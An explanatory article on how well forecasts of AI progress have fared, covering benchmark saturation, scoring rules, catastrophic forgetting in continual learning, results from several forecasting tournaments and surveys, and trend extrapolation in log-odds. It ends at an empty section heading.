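# Predicting near-term progress in machine learning, and why continual learning stays open

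## What is being predicted, and the terms needed

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its best-known products today are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers, companies and governments try to predict what these models will be able to do in one to three years, because they have to plan spending and regulation at least that far ahead. Their predictions are often far off. Some problems that looked hard were solved within months, while others, including continual learning, have stayed open for decades. Continual learning means getting a model to keep learning after its release without losing what it already knows.

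### How a model learns, and why it then stops

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are the numbers inside the function that determine those probabilities. Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, has about 494 million weights, and models a hundred times that size are common.

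Training sets the model's weights, which start out random. A training program feeds the model a passage of text, checks what probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a loss, which is high when that probability was low. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, moves every weight slightly in its direction, and goes on to the next passage. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help it predict text. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a new and much smaller set of data, such as sample conversations or medical exam questions.

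After training, the weights stop changing. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes a leading model as "trained once, frozen, and shipped". One reason is that updating every weight takes a lot of computation, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) calls it unrealistic for frequent adaptation after release. Another reason is quality control. A developer can test one set of weights and serve it to everybody, but because all answers depend on the same weights, changing them may alter any answer and affect abilities that nobody thought to test again. Companies release new versions, sometimes every few weeks, but they make these in-house and then freeze them too.

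A frozen model can still use new information placed in its context, the text it receives at the time of use. If a user pastes a company's holiday policy into a conversation, the model can answer questions about it, but it won't have that information in a new conversation unless the document is included again. Context can improve a model's answers considerably. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to estimate the nutrients in a meal, then added its answers to the context of Google's much stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini's average error fell from 17.4 to 14.1, lower than either model's error alone, with no change to Gemini's weights. Researchers disagree about whether enough well-managed context could replace learning in the weights.

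### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MedMCQA, for example, consists of medical exam questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 34.4% for the small Qwen model described above. Such scores are easy to produce and to compare over time, which makes them natural to forecast.

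Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that scores get close to the ceiling and stop showing progress. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computing exp(−R²). A value near 1 means that the top five models are practically indistinguishable. If their scores are close together but low, "stagnation" is the better word, since a new kind of model may still score clearly higher. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 were highly or very highly saturated, and saturation was worse among older ones.

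The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To keep huge test sets from dominating, they treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. For example, a hypothetical test of 10,000 questions is treated as having 100. If the best model gets 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the test has an index of 0.82 and counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions counted, the index would be practically zero, because the two-point gap would then count as a real difference. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks kept their category, but the ranking stayed much the same, so the link between saturation and age is more reliable than the count.

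Even when scores on a benchmark are far from the maximum, they measure only the abilities its questions test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks to see whether they test the abilities they are named for, and found a weakness in nearly every paper. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which also warns of contamination, where test questions leak into the training data and the score partly reflects memorization. A steady score can also hide losses in other abilities. In *CapTrack* (2026), Thede, Winzeck and colleagues further trained a Qwen model with 80 billion weights on legal data. Its scores on a standard knowledge test and a standard instruction-following test changed by less than 1%, but its robustness across languages dropped by 16.4%.

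### What a forecast can be about

"AI will get better at medicine" could be a prediction about any of four things. The narrowest is training loss, which tends to fall fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power. Researchers often convert it into perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 13 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 13 equally likely tokens.

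A forecast can also be about a benchmark score, such as the best result on MedMCQA next December. Loss and score need not move together. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their small Qwen model on medical questions, its exam score rose from 34.4% to 39.8%, but its perplexity on general text, which increases with loss, worsened from 13.1 to 18.9.

Another kind of prediction is that a named problem will be solved. For a mathematical conjecture, there may be no trend in partial scores to extend, because a mathematician either has a proof or doesn't. Problems in machine learning itself, including continual learning, are harder to define because people first have to agree on what would count as a solution.

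The last kind of prediction is about effects in the world, such as whether hospitals adopt a medical model and whether their patients do better. These effects depend on prices, law and working habits as well as on the model, so a forecaster can be right about a benchmark score and badly wrong about hospitals.

### How to state a forecast and how to score it

Many confident opinions about AI can't be checked. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, contrasts "AIs can never reason" with the claim that no AI system will ever beat a human at Go, a board game. A match can refute the claim about Go, but it is hard to say what would refute the claim about reasoning, because it has no resolution criterion, the rule, fixed in advance, that decides how a forecast question came out. A good criterion settles small details, so that two people who disagreed can't watch the same event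 and both claim to have been right. For his own list of about 30 questions, Carlini specifies that an AI system may search the internet and run programs but may not receive human input.

The forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. For a yes/no question, one number is enough to specify it, such as 80% for yes. For a quantity, the forecast spreads probability over a range of values. For example, a forecaster might put next year's best score on some benchmark at 74%, with a 5% chance that it ends below 60% and a 5% chance that it ends above 85%. Carlini asks for ranges like the one from 60% to 85% here, which the respondent is 90% sure contains the answer.

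Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast into a penalty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a model will pass some threshold by the end of the year. If it passes, the penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it fails, the penalty is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecaster who says 50% on every question always gets 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

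Squaring the difference rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) point out that the unsquared difference lacks it. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 70% would minimize the expected penalty by stating 100%, which lowers it from 0.42 to 0.30.

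The log score is also proper, and it penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance that a famous open problem will be solved within a year, another gives 10%, and the problem is solved. Their log scores are 4.61 and 2.30, while their Brier scores are much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81. A forecaster who had said 0% would receive an infinite log penalty. The forecasting site Metaculus uses versions of this rule, according to *Scoring Rules*. Language model training in effect uses it too, because the loss is the log score of the model's forecasts of the next token.

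A forecaster is calibrated when their probabilities match how often events happen. For example, it snows on 90% of the days they give a 90% chance of snow.

### Continual learning and catastrophic forgetting

Continual learning means learning from a stream of new experience while keeping what one learned before. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new, which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989. Roughly, the new training overwrites weights that the old abilities relied on. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on thousands of medical questions. The model gets better at answering such questions, but when a doctor gives it a long referral letter and asks which drugs the patient reacts badly to, it gets the answer wrong, though it used to be good at finding answers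 in a text. *Fine-tuning medical language models for enhanced long-contextual understanding and domain expertise*, published in 2025, describes how models that gain specialist knowledge tend to get worse at following instructions and understanding long texts.

How much a model loses when fine-tuned varies a great deal. Tang, Hua and colleagues compared eight models fine-tuned for coding with the models they came from, and found that the average score on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test, fell from 86.1% to 62.5%. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on the same 4,000 medical questions. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 64.0% to 45.3% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, whereas Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 71.8% to 69.5%.

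Some training procedures seem to avoid the loss. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) tested clinical models in eight combinations of size and family. After further pretraining and a final step of merging weights, their average on general German-language benchmarks matched or beat that of the original models in all eight. This is encouraging, but Thede and colleagues found that averages of this sort can stay flat while other abilities decay.

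A model can also fail by retaining too much. If it still names last year's office-holder after training on this year's news, it is doing what *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls "catastrophic memorizing". The paper proposes a broader definition of continual learning, as growing competence while the world changes. Under that definition, a good learner has to overwrite some beliefs and keep the rest.

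### Surprises in both directions

Carlini remarks that people forget both what they thought was impossible a few years ago and which unsolved problems they once thought were trivial. Go is an example of the first. Before DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, people generally expected such a win to be at least ten years away.

Continual learning looks like a case of the second. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on the same tests, and none handled every kind of change well. Douglas's forecast has no resolution criterion, so people could disagree about what counts as "satisfying". But in the autumn of 2026, researchers were still publishing new papers on how to contain a problem that psychologists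 described in 1989.

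## How well near-term forecasts have done

Many AI forecasts are more precise than Douglas's. Since 2019, several groups have collected numerical forecasts under rules they fixed in advance. Enough of the forecast questions have now resolved to show the size and direction of the errors.

### Benchmarks that rose faster than forecast

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. Forecasters from Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities, predicted the best score that any system would reach by June 30 of each of the next four years. Each question carried a $5,000 prize pool. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU, the broad knowledge test, and MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The other two tested whether models could recognize actions in videos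 and classify images altered to mislead them.

For June 2022, the contestants' central forecast on MATH was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva achieved the best score, 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best model got about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the contestants' distributions, which means the contestants had considered progress this fast nearly impossible. They did better on the vision benchmarks. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than they expected and robustness to altered images somewhat more slowly, but they had given both outcomes some real probability.

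Part of the miss on MATH was bad luck. Google published its result on the day the question resolved, so a delay of one day would have made the forecast look much better. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution contestants could enter. But Eli Lifland, who took part, wrote afterwards that even without the limit, the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast MATH scores for 2026 without that limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50.3% by then, but Minerva reached that level four years early. Steinhardt had earlier been surprised by how optimistic the Hypermind contestants were, since they expected scores above 50% by 2025.

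Some forecasts made a year later were more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, which fell at his 41st percentile (he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower). The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH right but again missed MMLU by a wide margin, even though they had a month more information than Steinhardt and he had said publicly that their median of 72.5% looked too low. Two questions are too few to show that anyone is a good forecaster, but people who followed the research closely could now forecast these two benchmarks a year ahead, which they could not do in 2021.

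### The Persuasion Tournament

Also in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments). They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that have resolved.

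One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. The Brier penalty is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 for superforecasters and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 for experts, far above the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The log score separates the two groups more clearly, with 3.77 for superforecasters and 2.45 for experts.

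One such surprise proves little, because events with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 cases. But the same forecasters also underestimated progress on three language benchmarks. Superforecasters gave the outcome on MATH a 9.3% chance, the one on MMLU 7.2%, and the one on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, 20.1%. Experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 using the experts'. But better language models raised all the scores together, so it is fairer to count the superforecasters' errors as one large mistake about language models than as four.

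Forecasters could have seen part of that mistake at the time. In the first round of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Models passed that mark by June 2023. Minerva's score of 50.3% had come out around the time they were forecasting, and many seem to have missed it.

The participants were far too hopeful about green technology, so they weren't gloomy about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

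Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extrapolating the trend (fitting a curve to past values and extending it). The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and "no change" is hard to beat on those. It would have done very badly on MATH. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

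### Forecasts of things other than benchmarks

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament gives a better idea of whether forecasters underestimate AI progress in general or only benchmark scores. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned it in 2019, with 111 questions and horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzes the 69 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. They had overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. These errors were in opposite directions, so the 69 questions together showed no overall bias.

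The AI forecasts did show low accuracy. In Metaculus's version of the log score, higher is better, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over a question's whole range scores zero. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions on the site with numerical answers, and about 30% of them did worse than an even spread. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years out were less accurate than forecasts of less than a year. When the crowd was too optimistic, it tended to miss by a wide margin, with the true value falling below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th.

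Some of these questions had little to do with AI progress. One group concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another concerned the number of new papers, which in any six months depends on conference deadlines. Prieto also notes that most of the questions resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The low scores are still notable because crowds usually forecast well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

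### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress through the end of that year, and 421 people responded. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, 73% of them had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised some of the starting scores.

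| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
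| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name advancing technology as the top US problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than those from 2021. The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench median was off by as much as 20 points. Respondents slightly overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, so their errors were not all underestimates.

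Percentage points can mislead because a gain from 85% to 90% is usually harder than one from 50% to 55%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), allow for this by stretching both ends of the scale. In log-odds, the forecasts were 0.55 too high for SWE-bench Verified and 0.57 too low for OSWorld, so the two errors were about the same size, although the SWE-bench Verified error looks smaller in the table. The error on Cybench was 1.03.

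Forecasts of revenue and public opinion were worse. The companies' revenue was almost twice the median forecast, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' true total was about $6.4 billion. But even with that starting figure, many forecasts would probably have been too low, because many respondents who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem rose, but only to about a third of the median forecast.

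Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few for a firm conclusion. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

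Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. In the Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy was likewise uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risk. Accuracy over one year is therefore weak evidence of whose view of the next twenty years is right.

### Predictions that came too early

By contrast, forecasters who set out a fast scenario, or announced a striking prediction in public, have mostly overestimated the pace of progress. The best documented case is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, which describes very fast progress through 2027 and attaches numbers to many of the steps. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, 12 months of progress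 in the scenario would take a little over 18 months.

The average combines predictions that fared very differently. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, not in June as predicted. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. The average also depends on the method used. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories of prediction, and without that step the mean pace would have been 75%.

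In July 2026 the AI Futures Project added a note that newer data put the pace at about 75%, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may come from leaving out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor one on SWE-bench Verified. The biggest forecasting error in the update was about how much the public cares about AI, the same quantity that the AI Digest respondents overestimated.

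The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review, has graded its own one-year predictions since 2018. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses out of 69. This record is hard to judge because the predictions carry no probabilities and many of them concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. A forecaster who always said "no" to such events would have a high hit rate without being informative. The report attributes most of its misses to timing. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of US export controls.

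Predictions by well-known people did even worse. *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 public predictions about 2025, nine of which overestimated AI progress. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of the year. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which the review marks as false in the relevant sense. One of the 12 was about continual learning, and it also failed. Its author believed that within six months researchers would produce a small model at the level of GPT-4 that constantly updated its weights, giving it effectively unlimited context.

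AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that tracks the "loudest" predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had graded five of them and counted four as misses, including Musk's and Amodei's. The one hit was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

Such lists are weak evidence about forecasters in general because, as *2025 in AI predictions* points out, people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. Someone who expects an ordinary year has no reason to announce it, and few people would repeat the prediction.

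### The 18 months to October 2026

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and takes part in forecasting panels, compared several groups' forecasts over the same period in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well.

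Much of the evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In August 2025 Todd, a panel member, forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Months before Todd's more cautious FrontierMath forecast, the AI Digest respondents had predicted that the score would already be 40% at the end of 2025.

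In April 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

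AI revenue and workplace use also exceeded the panel's forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it was $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected AI to be helping with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but the share was 5.7%. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, with $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd adds that the scenario showed what its authors thought was the most likely course of events, which was faster than their median expectation, so a grade of 75% overstates their error. Most forecasters were right about the wider economy, expecting no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

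The largest errors concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. If the September result counts as a yes, Todd's Brier penalty on this question is 0.86, close to the experts' penalty on the Olympiad question. A prediction listed in *2025 in AI predictions* gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025. It missed by about nine months, and its penalty is 0.36.

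The errors in this period's forecasts may turn out to be less one-sided than they look now. A forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as a record score or revenue total passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until its deadline. Many LEAP questions run to the end of 2026 or to 2030, and Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may yet prove too optimistic.

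LEAP panelists also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares the forecasts of language models with those of superforecasters. In October 2025, the best model in one sample had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in about 15 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* therefore projected parity for late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In February 2026, LEAP panelists gave later median dates for AI to beat the superforecasters, with 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

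By July 2026, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute states its conclusion in the title of *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate contest, ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by only 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A straight line did better than the medians of all three groups of people, much as trend extrapolation did in the Persuasion Tournament.

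### Technology and politics

Some forecasters conclude from this history that technology is easier to predict than politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues this using *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves as they reasoned, then to act as agents. He also estimated the size of the largest training run in 2024. These forecasts mostly held up. His forecasts of a surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifts people's political views, and an internet split along ideological lines came true only in part or not at all. *AI 2027* shows the same pattern. In its scenario, China centralizes its AI companies by mid-2026, but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

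Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can extend trends in computing power or test scores, but have no such trends for what voters or governments will do. The scored exercises give this some support. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern, as did *AI 2027*. In the State of AI Report, counting partial hits as half, predictions about research scored 63% and those about geopolitics 38%. However, predictions about policy scored 67%. There were only six predictions about policy and four about geopolitics, so one different outcome would change either score noticeably.

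The Persuasion Tournament also shows that technological quantities can be hard to predict, since forecasts of hydrogen and carbon capture missed badly. Forecasts seem to do better when a quantity has a long series of past measurements and steady investment behind it, but they can still be inaccurate. Forecasters usually got the direction of AI technology right and its speed wrong, whereas in politics and culture they often expected changes that never came.

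### Whether the record is poor

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, complain that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. Steinhardt's contest had four benchmarks and the AI Digest survey had 11 questions. The results on most of these depended on the same few advances in language models. If those advances had come a year later, many of the bad forecasts would have been good.

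The choice of questions also tends to make errors in percentage points look like underestimates, even for an unbiased forecaster. People commission forecasts about benchmarks that are still hard, where scores have far more room to rise than to fall. When contestants forecast 12.7% on MATH, the result could have been at most 12.7 points lower but up to 87 points higher. This asymmetry can't explain why the results fell in the far tails of the distributions, since a calibrated forecaster allows for it by making the upper tail wider.

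The Metaculus tournament and the Persuasion Tournament are least affected by selection of questions. In both, the organizers fixed a long list of questions before anybody knew the answers, including some on subjects where progress might disappoint. Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in both tournaments, so the tendency to underestimate was real, at least for forecasts made between 2019 and 2022.

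Superforecasters have predicted AI benchmark results poorly at every horizon from a few months to three years, and the LEAP results suggest that they had not improved much by early 2026. People who follow AI research closely have a better record than their reputation suggests. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd predicted benchmark results well one year ahead in 2023, as did the AI Digest respondents in 2025, though panelists with similar knowledge greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath soon afterwards. The revenue of AI companies has exceeded almost every forecast, including those of people who expected very fast progress. Company leaders and others who publicly predict striking events usually name dates that are too early, often by months rather than decades.

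Forecasts of when a specific problem will be solved have been the least accurate. The combined forecast of more than a thousand researchers was about 28 years too late on famous open problems in mathematics. The prediction that a constantly learning model would arrive within six months of 2025 was too early, though nobody can yet say by how much.

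## How forecasts are built and where they break

Most numerical forecasts of AI progress follow the same routine. A forecaster picks a quantity that somebody will measure again at the deadline, collects its past values, and extends a curve through them to get a single number. The forecaster then spreads probability around that number to allow for surprises and adjusts the result by judgment.

Steinhardt's forecast of the best MATH score for June 2023 took about an hour and turned out well. The best score had risen from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, or about 2.9 points a month, and a straight line at that pace gives 85.1% a year later. Steinhardt and his research group thought this was too high, because progress on earlier benchmarks had often slowed after one huge gain. At 60% of the old pace, the forecast drops to 71%. They also reached 71% by listing improvements that Minerva's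 developers had not yet made and guessing that these would add 21 points.

Steinhardt counted the major language models since the beginning of 2019, about 1.7 a year, to estimate the chance of a year without progress. If such models arrive at random, the chance of a year with none is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He put the chance of no significant progress on MATH from any source at 12%. His final median was 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. The actual score was 69.6%. His most important correction, from 85% to 71%, was based on a guess about how much progress would slow.

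### Scores that can't pass 100%

A straight line through percentages runs past 100% sooner or later, and Steinhardt's would have done so by the end of 2023. Forecasters therefore often fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0% and 100%:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here p is the score at time t, t₀ is the time at which the score reaches 50%, and k sets how steeply it rises. Dividing p by 1 − p and taking the natural logarithm gives

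ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(t − t₀)

which is a straight line. A score on a logistic curve therefore gains the same number of log-odds every year. With k = 1, it goes from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% in successive years.

A one-unit increase in log-odds multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.7. The scale suits test scores because a rise from 90% to 95% halves the number of wrong answers (a gain of 0.75), while a rise from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them (a gain of 0.20).

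But equal steps in log-odds need not be equal steps in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally* points out that a person whose chance of outscoring you on a math test goes from 50% to 73% to 88% has not gained one and then two units of mathematical ability over you. Using log-odds also doesn't help predict one-off jumps. Extrapolating Steinhardt's two data points in log-odds gives 88% for June 2023, which is even further from the true score than the straight-line extrapolation in percentages.

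### FrontierMath in 2025

The AI Digest survey shows how much measured progress can depend on the starting point. The survey first listed 2.0% as the best score on FrontierMath. Weeks later OpenAI announced o3 with a score of 24%, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. In log-odds, these scores are −3.89, −1.15 and −0.38. The gain is about 3.5 from the first baseline and about 0.8 from the second, so nearly four fifths of the apparent progress in 2025 came before the year began.

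It also matters who ran the test. The 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, whereas Epoch AI measured the final score, and the best it got from o3 was 18.7%. Using only Epoch's measurements, the gain is 1.1. Each baseline implies a different pace, and a forecaster who carried that pace forward for another year would have arrived at very different scores:

| Starting score | Gain by the end of 2025, in log-odds | Score at the end of 2026 at the same pace |
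|---|---|---|
| 2.0% (before o3) | 3.5 | 96% |
| 18.7% (o3, measured by Epoch AI) | 1.1 | 67% |
| 24% (o3, measured by OpenAI) | 0.8 | 60% |

FrontierMath scores reached 94% in September 2026, so the stale baseline would have given the best forecast. That was largely luck, but it could happen because scores on this benchmark rise in jumps. A starting point just after a jump leaves that jump out of the estimated pace, so the estimate is too low if more jumps follow.

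The survey's median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right, but this was also partly luck, because two errors partly cancelled out. The median forecast from people who answered before o3 was about 30% below the final score, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high. Epoch's analyst had expected a score above 50%, and thought 75% was reasonable, because about a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level. But models did not solve the problems in order of difficulty, partly because they could guess some answers using informal arguments.

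### What breaks a trend

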